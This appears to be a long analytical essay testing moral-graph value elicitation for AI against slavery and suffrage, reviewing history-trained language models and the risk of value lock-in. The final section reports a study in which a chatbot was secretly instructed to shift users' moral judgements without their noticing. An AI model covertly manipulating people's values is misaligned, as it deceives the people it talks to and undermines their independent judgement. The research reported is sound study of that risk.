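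Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that participants' own accounts of how their values changed might one day replace the generated stories. This would swap the model's bias for the crowd's. A sample of free Virginians would have included some people who had freed their slaves, and probably many more who had once felt uneasy about slavery but got used to it.

### Three cards and three crowds

For the ratings, take a slaveholder who could live by any of three cards:

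- Firm mastery: he attends to obedience and order.
- Kind mastery: he attends to whether the people he holds eat enough, rest when they are ill and escape the whip.
- Respect for liberty: he attends to whether each of them is free to leave.

This example assumes that almost everyone agrees a man grows wiser by moving from firm to kind mastery, so the software draws that arrow. It also assumes that 10% of free raters and 95% of enslaved raters would say he grows wiser again by moving from kind mastery to respect for liberty. No survey supports either figure. The 95% is a guess based on the risks that enslaved people took to escape even mild owners. The 10% is meant for free Americans, and the share might well have been higher among British raters in the 1790s.

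The result then depends on who is in the crowd. Counting children, enslaved people made up about 12.6% of the United States population and about 57% of South Carolina's in the 1860 census. If 95% of enslaved people and 10% of everyone else say yes, then about 21% of a representative sample of everyone in the country would say yes.

| Crowd | Enslaved raters | Call the move to liberty wiser | Majority rule | Stricter rule |
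|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free people only | 0% | 10% | No arrow | No arrow |
| United States, 1860 | 12.6% | 21% | No arrow | No arrow |
| South Carolina, 1860 | 57% | 58% | Arrow to liberty | No arrow |

Only the South Carolina sample produces a majority. Even there, the stricter rule in the October 2023 report would probably reject the arrow, because 42% of the raters did not say yes. If they all said the man had grown less wise, they would surely count as a substantial minority. If they split evenly between "less wise", "an unrelated concern" and "unsure", no single group would be large, but the answers would be badly scattered, with an entropy of about 1.65 bits out of a maximum of 2 for four possible answers.

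The results are not very sensitive to these guesses. In the sample of the whole country, about 44% of free raters would have to say yes to produce a majority, so the guess of 10% could be four times too low without changing the result. In South Carolina there would be a majority even if every free rater said no, since the enslaved raters who said yes would be 54% of the sample. Leaving enslaved people out, as nearly every official count of opinion did at the time, would reduce the share saying yes there from 58% to 10%.

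Luck would also matter, because with about 15 raters for each arrow, as in the 2023 trial, a random sample of South Carolina's population would still fail to produce a majority about one time in four.

### What the missing arrow does to the scores

For these scores, each card passes 0.85 of its PageRank score along its arrows and splits the rest equally among all the cards. A card with no outgoing arrow splits its whole score equally among all the cards, so the scores add up to 1.

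Suppose the graph has both arrows, from firm to kind mastery and from kind mastery to liberty. Each card gets a score of *k* from this equal sharing. Firm mastery has no incoming arrows, so its total score is *k*. Kind mastery gets *k* plus 0.85 of firm mastery's score, which makes 1.85*k*. Liberty gets *k* plus 0.85 of kind mastery's score, or about 2.57*k*. The three scores must add up to 1, so *k* is about 0.18 and liberty has the highest score, about 0.47.

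Without the arrow to liberty, kind mastery gets 1.85*k* and the other two cards get *k* each, so kind mastery wins with 0.48. The table also shows two other possibilities.

| Arrows in the graph | Firm mastery | Kind mastery | Respect for liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm to kind, kind to liberty | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Firm to kind only | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Firm to kind, liberty to kind | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
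| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second row is the worrying one. Nobody in it said that kindness to slaves is wiser than freeing them, and 58% of raters in South Carolina said that freeing them is wiser. Yet once the software drops the disputed arrow, kind mastery scores almost twice as much as liberty, and liberty ties with firm mastery. Dropping a contested arrow therefore favours the milder form of the existing practice, because everyone agrees that it is better than the harsher form.

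The third row shows what a hostile crowd might produce if it also read the planter's version of the story, in which a man gives up on emancipation and settles for kindness. A free crowd that approved of that story would give kind mastery a score of 0.57.

Klingefjord and colleagues write that when raters can't agree and an arrow is dropped, the graph makes no recommendation between the two values, which lets it be pluralistic and leaves the model some discretion. But the scores still rank one value above the other. In one of the training methods they propose, the software looks up the highest-ranking value for the context, and annotators or another model then judge each possible reply by how well it follows that value. A chatbot trained this way on the second graph would learn to advise kind mastery.

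The result depends on which cards are in the graph. If we add a fourth, such as denouncing slaveholders in public, and everyone agrees that respect for liberty is wiser, liberty gains an incoming arrow of its own and ties with kind mastery at 0.32. An abolitionist value could therefore rank higher if abolitionists supplied plenty of less wise cards beneath it, which is an odd thing for its rank to depend on. A simpler remedy would be to report no winner whenever at least one rival has no chain of arrows connecting it to the leading card.

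### The same steps for votes for women

A reconstruction for women's suffrage could use a husband who moves from strict authority over his wife to considerate guardianship, and then to treating her political judgement as equal to his. The numbers are harder to guess than for slavery because the evidence of what women thought is weak.

Men's votes at least show how the two rules would differ. Suppose that New York's men had rated wisdom as they voted on suffrage. In 1915, when 43% were in favour, neither rule would have produced the last arrow. In 1917, when 54% were in favour, the majority rule would have produced it, but the stricter rule would have kept considerate guardianship on top because 46% were still opposed. Even in Switzerland in 1971, a third of the men voted no, which might still count as a substantial minority. The stricter rule could therefore have kept guardianship first for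 years after men had agreed to let women vote.

If many men who voted no would still have called such a husband wiser, the arrow could have appeared before the law. The reconstruction can't show whether they would have, because it relies on assumed answers from the raters.

### Simulated juries from three centuries

The nearest published experiment, Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries but didn't build a moral graph. The jurors ranked possible AI responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Each juror consisted of six weights, which set how much it favoured or disfavoured care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three-quarters of the sixteenth-century jurors were "traditionalists", whose average weight on equality was −1. In the twenty-first century, 70%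 were "progressives", whose average weight on equality was 1.2. Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 for each century, and 200 more that mixed all three.

On gender equality, the juries from each century most often chose a different response, whichever of four voting rules Freedman used. The mixed juries' choice depended on the rule. The sixteenth-century juries' favourite usually won when Freedman counted first choices, or eliminated the weakest response and transferred its votes. The twentieth-century juries' favourite usually won when Freedman gave points for every place in the ranking, or counted head-to-head victories. The twenty-first-century juries' favourite did not come first under any rule. The questions on marriage followed much the same pattern, but on witchcraft the mixed juries agreed with the sixteenth- and twentieth-century juries under every rule.

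Freedman set the weights by hand to match broad assumptions about each period, so the experiment isn't evidence of what people in the sixteenth century thought. The jurors also ranked the responses by preference and did not judge whether anyone had grown wiser. But the mixed juries show the same problem as the South Carolina sample: when a crowd contains groups with very different values, whoever chooses the counting rule may also determine the outcome.

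### The value that rose

The designers' best evidence that a moral graph can lift a minority's value comes from the abortion scenario in the 2023 trial. To see what happened to the values of people with first-hand experience, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model search the interviews for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. It found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13.

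The researchers then tracked that value's rank as they added more of the participants' answers. It rose towards the top when they ranked values by PageRank, but slipped slightly when they ranked them by the number of direct votes. The designers see this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are.

If the method does this reliably, it is a serious reply to the historical test. Enslaved people were the experts on slavery. If each of those 60 conversations came from a different person, they represent 12% of the trial's 500 participants, which is about the enslaved share of the United States population in 1860. On this view, the free majority would have seen from the stories that enslaved people understood something it had missed, and PageRank would have turned that judgement into a high ranking for their values.

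But the evidence is thin. Klingefjord and colleagues chart one value from one scenario. They don't report what happened to the other 19, which accounted for most of the 60 conversations, so the abstract's statement that expert values "often" rise goes well beyond this result. Personal autonomy was also a familiar ideal to Americans in 2023, including many who had never considered an abortion, and the raters risked nothing by agreeing that a chatbot should respect it.

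More importantly, the value rose because other people drew arrows towards it, and PageRank gave those arrows more weight than a simple count would have. In the reconstruction, only 10% of free raters would draw the arrow to liberty, so under either rule PageRank would have no such arrow to weight.

PageRank also has no general tendency to favour minorities. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) turned a modified version of it into a voting rule and tested it on nearly 2,000 ranked-choice elections and more than 20,000 internet polls. At the usual settings, it always found the candidate who would have beaten every rival head-to-head, if there was one. A moral graph differs from an election, since raters compare only some of the pairs and judge wisdom instead of stating a preference. Still, if a minority's value does well in a moral graph, the likely reason is that being asked about wisdom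 led people outside the minority to favour it. Nobody knows whether the question would have had that effect in the case of slavery.

Researchers could repeat the "Informed Autonomy" analysis on a question where most raters would lose something by agreeing with the experts, such as how landlords should treat tenants, using a sample made up mostly of landlords. If the tenants' value still rose, the historical objection would be much weaker.

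### Questions where someone has to lose

The designers could also reject the whole reconstruction, because they never intended the method for questions where one group has to lose for another to win. Slavery may have been such a question. The August 2023 post says that the process should resist misuse "by the powerful against the powerless, the numerous against minorities". For such a question, the process should give no answer and pass the dispute to some other procedure.

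This is a reasonable limit, and the designers stated it before running the trial. The test still applies, because someone has to recognize that a question is of this type. According to the August post, loops in the graph should reveal such questions, because members of each group will call their own value wiser and the arrows will point in conflicting directions. The designers would then delete the arrows around the loop and discard the related votes. In the trial, they left the arrows of the one small loop out of the ranking.

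None of the three crowds would have produced a loop. Under the majority rule, two cards can have only one arrow between them, so a loop needs at least three cards. A loop in South Carolina would also need a majority who thought a man grew wiser by moving from respect for liberty back to firm mastery, and enslaved people alone could have prevented that. The stricter rule deletes the contested arrow before any loop can form. In the free crowd, 90% of the raters agree, so there is hardly any conflict to detect.

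The software could look for loops among individual votes instead. Enslaved raters' votes would point from kind mastery to liberty, and many slaveholders' votes would point back, making a loop of two cards. But a single careless answer could create the same pattern on any question, so the designers would need to set a minimum number of conflicting votes. The smaller the losing side, the more likely its votes are to fall below that minimum. If the sample excludes enslaved people, as a sample of free adults does, their dispute with slaveholders can look like a consensus.

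Detection, if it worked, would stop the method from presenting kind mastery as the wisest choice. Deleting every arrow around the dispute, including the one from firm to kind mastery, leaves all three cards tied at 0.33 (the last row of the table of scores). But this would also remove the one judgement everybody agreed on, that kind mastery is wiser than firm mastery, so a chatbot built on the graph would have no reason to prefer a kind master to a cruel one.

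The designers could instead screen out win-lose questions before anyone starts. But the question in the reconstruction, what a slaveholder owes the people he holds, looks like an ordinary request for advice. Free people designing such a survey in 1780 might have grouped it with questions about running a household. To see a dispute, they would have needed to recognise enslaved people as a party to it, and many did not.

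Once the method has found a win-lose question, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest either settling it by another method, such as voting, or splitting the model into personalised versions. If people voted as they rated wisdom, liberty would get 21% of the vote in the country as a whole and 10% among free people, so it would win only in places like South Carolina, and only if enslaved people could vote. With personalised models, a slaveholder would get advice based on slaveholders' values, and the people he enslaved would still live with the results.

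A separate set of shared rules could also address the question. Edelman and colleagues distinguish personal values from norms, the rules a community expects everyone to follow, and they mention theories on which a good norm is one that nobody could reasonably reject. Slavery fails that test because an enslaved person could reasonably reject it. But moral graph elicitation collects values, so a separate procedure would have to establish the norm and override the graph where the two conflict.

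Klingefjord and colleagues also warn that the method may do badly where no humans have become wise. That would excuse a failure to capture something nobody had yet understood, but plenty of people in 1860 understood what was wrong with kind mastery, above all the nearly four million who were enslaved. Their value is already on a card in the reconstruction, and it loses because the judgements of most raters, or the rule for drawing arrows, leave it without an arrow.

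## Can language models trained on old texts stand in for past crowds?

Nobody can survey the free adults of 1780, but researchers could train a language model only on what people had written by then. They could give it the story of the kind master, ask whether he became wiser when he freed his slaves, and use its answers in place of invented ones. An ordinary chatbot is a poor substitute because its training text includes two centuries of later argument about slavery and the outcome of that argument.

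Several groups have built language models trained on historical texts, but most were trained partly on texts written long after slavery had ended. Nobody appears to have published such a model's answer to a wisdom question about slavery or votes for women. Even a very good model would mainly reflect the views of people whose words were printed, and many of the people who matter most to the historical test were never published.

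### Building a model that stops in 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM, a language model with 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They collected 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913, then removed later additions to the scans, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. They trained the model to predict each next token, going through the collection about two and a half times.

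A model trained this way can only continue a text. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on examples written by people today or by other chatbots, which would bring modern opinions back in. Luo and colleagues instead built their example answers from documents written before 1913. Software rejected any answer containing a word that was not in its source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". Claude, a modern model, wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote the questions for a set of 287,860 examples.

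The word rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern preferences may still have influenced the training data, because a modern model also filtered the question-and-answer pairs for quality. If that model rated humane or even-handed answers more highly, TypewriterLM could have learned the same preference from entirely old sentences.

### Testing for later knowledge

Researchers can check a model's cut-off by measuring the probability it assigns to descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues gave TypewriterLM short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model assigns probability *p* to an *n*-byte description, its "surprise" in bits per byte is −log₂(*p*)/*n*. TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.24 for events up to its cut-off and 1.60 for later ones. A modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat from decade to decade, so the cut-off had a real effect.

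An average can hide a few leaks, so the researchers also asked the model about 1,744 of the events. The version trained on the larger set of examples gave the right year and some further correct detail for 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones, which was a single event. This low figure is only limited evidence against leaks, because a model that recalls so little of the text it was meant to be trained on would also recall little of any text included by mistake.

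Some later information still leaked into the models. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that description to the Journal of the House of Representatives. Their software had dated each journal by its first year, 1789 in this case, so volumes from the 1960s or later could be labelled as eighteenth-century text.

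This leak is worse for the historical test than the one about Czechoslovakia, because a model trained on congressional praise of the civil rights movement is a doubtful guide to what people in 1913 thought about race. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values may have leaked too, and that such leaks are hard to detect because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

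Searching for words that could not have appeared at the time catches some of the later text that has leaked into a collection before a model is trained on it. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did this for a collection of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918 and found "hitler" in 331 documents with catalogue dates in that period. Such documents are easy to remove, but the search would miss a modern essay on the dignity of labour if it contained no such words, as it might not.

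### Talkie and Ranke-4B

Talkie has 13 billion parameters, more than TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call it a "vintage" language model in *Introducing talkie* (2026). According to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026), they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and based its chat version on reference works from the same period.

Talkie contains far more historical knowledge than TypewriterLM, but later knowledge has also leaked into it. Luo and colleagues report that it can name the US president in 1936, and that in one of their earlier runs it dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. They also say that its chat version was trained using feedback from a modern AI, which tends to bring in modern habits of thought. Yet this version is easier to question, as it correctly recalled 34.5% of the earlier events, against 2.9% for the version without chat training.

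Ranke-4B is a family of language models from the University of Zurich. According to daily.dev, their training texts have cut-off dates of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Comparing the 1913 and 1929 models could show whether answers about women voting changed over the period in which Britain and the United States gave women the vote.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events leaked |
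|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, before 1931 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, five cut-offs from 1913 to 1946 | Not tested | Not tested |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London texts, 1800–1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns use Luo and colleagues' strict standard, which requires the right year. If an answer only has to show some knowledge of the event, Talkie's leaks rise to 0.9% and TypewriterLM's to 0.6%.

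None of these models suits the question about slavery in 1780. Three were trained on decades of writing from after abolition, and TimeCapsuleLLM's training texts start only seven years before Britain banned the slave trade. A model's training texts can also come from long before its cut-off date. Most of TypewriterLM's text was written between 1800 and 1900, so its answers may reflect Victorian views more than those of 1913.

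### Asking a modern model to play the past

Telling a modern chatbot to answer as if it lived in 1914 would be much cheaper than training a model on old texts. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well this works in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue them in the same style. They compared its output with that of GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

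A separate program estimated when each continuation had been written. The researchers compared these estimates with those for genuine passages, using a measure of divergence that is zero when two distributions match. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples did not help. Most of its continuations looked like twenty-first-century writing.

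Further training helped a lot. A smaller version of GPT-4o scored 0.002 after training on about two thousand period passages, slightly better than GPT-1914. But the dating program probably relied on surface style, so Underwood and colleagues also had expert readers judge the answers. They chose topics that people understood differently a century ago, such as beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. Each expert saw four answers to a question and had to pick the genuine one.

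| Source of the answer | How often readers took it for the original |
|---|---|
| Genuine text, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini with further training | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

If the readers had been guessing, each source would have received about 25%. The further training therefore produced fairly good imitations, though experts could still often tell them from authentic text. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. The result supports this conclusion only indirectly, because they did not show GPT-1914's answers to the human readers.

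An earlier attempt to have experts judge whether each answer was plausible for 1914 went badly. The experts agreed 79% of the time, but they found it hard to decide, for example, how ethnocentric an answer needed to be. Experts would face the same difficulty with a model's answer about slavery, which is a good reason to check such models against recorded behaviour instead.

### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to turn moral change across the centuries into a benchmark. They worried that AI systems would reinforce the moral mistakes of their own time, and they wanted to reward methods that keep up with moral progress or anticipate it. They made 18 models, two sizes for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first.

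These models are much less historical than TypewriterLM. Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on each century's texts. They had first used another modern model to clean the texts, instructing it to translate old English into modern English. The sixteenth-century model was therefore trained on a great deal of modern writing before the sixteenth-century texts, and much of the text from that century was in modern words.

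The researchers summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are in exactly the same proportions. The benchmark has three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, an AI system receives each century's moral preferences in turn and has to match them.
- In PG-Predict, it receives the same information but scores more for matching the values of later centuries.
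- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also influence the simulated humans, and the score depends on how close those humans come to the values of later centuries.

The best scores were 7.0 out of 8, 31.7 out of 45 and 39.0 out of 45. On PG-Predict, adopting the current century's values did slightly better than trying to forecast the next ones. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. The high scores mean little if the models for different centuries are nearly alike, as they were on some basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been stable, but concede that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends. The models' shared modern starting point seems at least as likely to explain the similarity.

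A printed example also suggests this. When the researchers asked about the relation between God and the King, the thirteenth-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject.

The forecasting method can also miss growing support for a moral minority. For each question, it records which of two answers a century's model prefers, as +1 or −1. In its simplest form, it then extends a straight line through the values for the last two centuries. If the preference changed from −1 to +1, the forecast is +3, a stronger preference for the new answer. If it was −1 both times, the forecast is −1 again. A cause whose support grew from 5% to 40% could therefore register as no change, and the method would start to forecast the cause's success only after it had won.

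Qiu and colleagues later trained a second set of models to capture historical values better and opened a leaderboard for other researchers' methods. TypewriterLM, by contrast, was trained from scratch, but it was tested on events, reasoning and following instructions, not on moral change.

### What the models have said about these causes

There is very little direct evidence of what a history model would say about slavery, race or votes for women. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues publish a model's answer on whether slavery was wrong or whether women should vote.

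On race, the closest thing to an answer comes from leaked information about the Civil Rights Act. Luo and colleagues gave the model the event "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA" and asked whether it could describe and date it. The reply was that the act had abolished segregation and "expanded freedom of choice by eliminating barriers to access" to services and schools. This reflects opinion in the 1960s or later, and reading it as the view of 1913 would be a serious mistake.

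Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. The models evidently retain old prejudice, as they must to stand in for past crowds, but the warning doesn't show what share of Poles held such views.

### Texts are not people

Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text. Each book had to be written, published and kept by a library. Records of London's Old Bailey court, which include the speech of many ordinary people, supply about one token in 1,400. The collection may well contain books by people who had escaped slavery, but most enslaved people never published anything. Similarly, almost four-fifths of the Polish collection comes from a single library in Kraków.

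The direction of the resulting bias isn't obvious. Abolitionists published a great deal, so a model might exaggerate their support among free people. It might also overrepresent the views of planters, who had the money and education to write books. Luo and colleagues say that their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", and such a source can't support a much stronger claim.

If a history model gives a 30% probability to the answer that the kind master grew wiser, the figure describes how texts like the story tend to continue, not the share of people who would have agreed. A sermon reprinted in twenty collections can influence the model twenty times, while a servant who wrote nothing has no influence. Asking the model 500 times does not produce 500 raters, because every answer comes from the same distribution.

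Telling the model to answer as a particular person does not solve this. If a researcher asks it to speak as an enslaved woman in South Carolina, it will draw on everything written about such women in its training texts, including slaveholders' claims that their slaves were content. The answer might then present a slaveholder's opinion as hers.

Underwood and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and others, who found that survey answers simulated by modern language models under-represent minority opinions. If models trained on old texts share that tendency, they will be least reliable about the moral minorities whose views the historical test is about.

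### A design that could work

A useful experiment would need models with several cut-off dates, such as 1780, 1800, 1830 and 1860 for slavery, and 1880, 1900 and 1914 for women's suffrage. Each model should be trained mainly on text from the thirty years before its cut-off, so that it represents that period instead of all earlier writing. Cost is no great obstacle for small models, since Kocur trained three for about $104. The difficulty is finding enough text, especially from before 1800, and making the models good enough to follow a story. TypewriterLM chose the sensible ending to short everyday passages 36% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

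Period wording would help. Luo and colleagues rewrote some of those passages in older prose, and TypewriterLM's score on them rose to 40%. Historians, rather than a modern chatbot, should write the stories for the experiment in similar prose, following the wording rules of *Time Machine Experiments*.

The researchers should also separate the texts by group, such as planters, abolitionists, formerly enslaved writers, suffragists and their opponents. They could not train a model from scratch on each group's writing. By Kocur's rule of thumb, ten million words would support a model of about a million parameters, roughly one seven-thousandth the size of TypewriterLM. It would be better to train one general model for the period and then train a separate copy further on each group's texts, which is close to an approach Underwood and colleagues suggest for studying the influence of novels. The differences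 between the copies would show how much each group's writing changes the answer.

Every change of heart should appear in both directions, and the result to report is the difference in approval:

support for liberty = P(wiser | kindness to liberty) − P(wiser | liberty to kindness)

If a model approves 70% of the time of a man who frees his slaves, and 65% of the time of a man who keeps them but treats them kindly, only five percentage points of its approval depend on whether he frees them. The researchers should also include stories with an uncontroversial answer, such as one about a drunkard who becomes sober, and should not use a model for the harder stories if it gets these wrong.

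Before anyone trusts the models' answers about wisdom, the models should have to predict something people did. The referendums on women's suffrage are the best available check. A model with a 1914 cut-off could answer the question New York's men voted on in 1915, and models of other states and dates could do the same. If the predictions don't track the recorded results, there is little reason to trust the answers about wisdom.

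A model that predicts votes well might still fail to predict wisdom ratings. Researchers could test this on living people by training a model on recent text written before the 2023 trial, giving it the stories from that trial and comparing its answers with those of the participants.

Researchers can't check a model this way for people who left neither votes nor books, so they should not use it to fill in those people's answers. Suppose a model estimates that 10% of free South Carolinians in 1860 would have called the man who freed his slaves wiser. If the researchers treat the answers of the enslaved 57% of the population as unknown, the share for the whole population could be from 4% to 61%. The model can't narrow that range, though historians can argue from escapes and revolts that the true figure was near the top of it.

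## Do methods that follow popularity lock in present opinion?

A popularity-sensitive method can repeat the moral errors of the people it surveys. It can also lead to value lock-in by making those errors harder to correct. The two claims need separate evidence. Suppose a researcher in 1780 had found that free Americans ranked being a kind master above freeing slaves, and had shown the results to no one. He would have recorded their error without prolonging it, because results can contribute to lock-in only if they influence what people believe.

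The first claim is close to certain whenever most raters are wrong. The second is plausible, but most of its support comes from mathematical models and simulations. The one large study of real chatbot users had mixed results.

### Why a larger crowd can do worse

Condorcet, the French philosopher who was prepared to leave most slaves in bondage for decades, also proved the best-known theorem about the accuracy of crowds, in 1785. Suppose that *n* people, where *n* is odd, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and nobody's answer depends on anyone else's. The probability that the majority is right is

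P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The table gives the result for crowds of different sizes.

| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
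| 1,001 | Almost 100% | Less than one chance in a billion |

The last column follows from the same theorem that people usually cite in favour of crowds. If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

When most people are wrong, adding raters makes a moral graph more likely to repeat their mistake. This is awkward because one of the six criteria Klingefjord and colleagues set for a good source of an AI's values is that it should be "scalable". If the values gathered from some number of people are good, those gathered from slightly more people should be wiser and relevant to more situations. Condorcet's theorem supports that hope only where raters tend to be right. Suppose that 40% of a crowd in 1780 would have said that the kind master grew wiser by freeing his slaves. Majority rule would produce an arrow to freedom about one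 time in five with 15 raters, but about one time in fifty with 101. The larger survey records the crowd's opinion more accurately, so it is less likely to depart from the crowd's mistake by chance.

A larger survey does help find values. If one person in a hundred would produce a card about respecting other people's liberty, a sample of 15 has a 14% chance of including such a person, and a sample of 500 has a 99% chance. Adding participants therefore makes the abolitionist's value more likely to appear in the graph, and also more likely to end up wherever the majority would put it.

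The theorem requires raters to be independent, but real raters are not. People living at the same time hear similar sermons and read similar newspapers, and raters of a moral graph may read the very same story. If everyone simply repeated what their culture taught them, and the culture was right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right 60% of the time, whatever its size. Shared upbringing therefore weakens both the gain and the loss in accuracy that the table shows for larger crowds, but a crowd of any size will still report a mistake that all its members share.

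### The date of the survey

Gallup, the American polling company, has asked since 1958 whether people approve of marriage between Black and white Americans. Approval rose from 4% that year to 94% in 2021. It did not pass 50% until the 1990s, more than twenty years after the Supreme Court struck down the last state laws against such marriages in 1967.

If people had rated wisdom the way they answered Gallup's polls on interracial marriage, the chance that most of fifteen randomly chosen raters in 1958 would have favored a story about a father who comes to welcome his daughter's marriage to a Black man would have been about one in thirty million. In 2021, a majority would almost certainly have favored it. A chatbot that followed these ratings would have given couples opposite advice in 1958 and 2021.

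Approval can differ from a wisdom rating. Some people in 1958 may have disapproved mainly because they expected others to make the couple's life miserable, and may still have thought the father in the story had grown wiser. But only 4% approved, so nearly half the population would have had to think this way for a majority to judge him wiser.

The Gallup series also counts against a simple version of the lock-in claim. American politicians paid attention to majority opinion throughout those decades, and it changed anyway. Following popular opinion doesn't stop it from changing as long as people can still meet the couples, hear arguments from outside the majority and raise children who disagree with them.

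Some people expect a method that followed today's public to make similar mistakes. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley argues that current AI models would become far more conservative if people voted on their values. His main example is a poll in which more Americans had a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding states in the Civil War. Masley allows that many of them may not have known who Davis was or may have confused him with Thomas Jefferson, so the poll is weak evidence about attitudes to slavery. He also mostly shares the values of the AI models he compares with the public. His preference for those models shows that he trusts their developers more than he trusts the average voter. That may be sensible now, but it is not a general rule, since some of the best-educated people in Charleston in 1780 were also among the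 largest slaveholders.

### Evan Williams on unrecognised wrongs

The historical test is relevant to the present only if today's raters can be as wrong as their predecessors were. The philosopher Evan Williams makes a similar claim in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), arguing that our own society is probably doing something gravely wrong without recognising it.

He argues first that nearly every past society did things we now find appalling while most of its members had clear consciences, so our own clear consciences are weak evidence that we are the exception. Second, he argues that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, what it owes them, or which problems are most urgent, and it has to be right about all of these to avoid a catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, a society with a 95% chance of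 being right on each of twenty independent questions has only a 36% chance of being right on all twenty.

Both arguments are open to objections. Modern societies have mass education, give the vote to groups that earlier societies excluded, and can learn from a long record of past errors, so the historical failure rate may be too pessimistic an estimate for them. The twenty questions are also unlikely to be independent. A society that has learned to listen to people it once ignored may do better on several questions at once, and so have a better chance of getting them all right. These objections lower the probability of an unrecognised catastrophe, but they seem unlikely to make it negligible, since people in 1900 could have made similar ones.

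Williams concludes that we should work to discover our errors and keep our institutions flexible enough to change quickly once we find them. An AI that made a society's values harder to change would undermine that flexibility, even if its own values were a fair summary of public opinion.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, make a related objection to giving an AI any fixed morality, which they say "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". They point out how quickly moral views changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people who had regarded privacy as close to sacred came to see refusing to share health data as irresponsible. They also think that, beyond a basic concern to limit suffering, morality adapts to circumstances and has no stable content. Their argument therefore supports letting an AI's values change, but gives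 much less reason to expect the later values to be better.

### From one survey to the next

Lock-in could happen through a loop with five steps.

1. Researchers survey people's values.
2. A developer trains an AI on the results.
3. People ask the AI for advice, or read what others have written with its help.
4. Some of them come to share the values behind its answers.
5. Researchers survey people again and treat their answers as fresh evidence.

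In the 1780 case, a troubled slaveholder asks the chatbot what he owes the people he holds, and it reassures him by advising him to treat them kindly. At the next survey he says that kindness is the wisest course. The researchers count him as one more independent supporter of that value, although he learned it from the chatbot. Concern about such feedback loops also led to the ProgressGym benchmark.

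Researchers have tested parts of the loop, but nobody appears to have followed all of it with real people. There is some direct evidence for the fourth step. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly, on a scale that ran up to 9. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5.

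When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. According to the abstract, the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

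The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is a problem because extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second attempt even without persuasion. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, because the ratings for those acts started at an average of 5.4 and had little distance to move. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. Still, if chatbots can change moral judgements in either direction, they could entrench an error or help correct one, depending on the values their developers give them.

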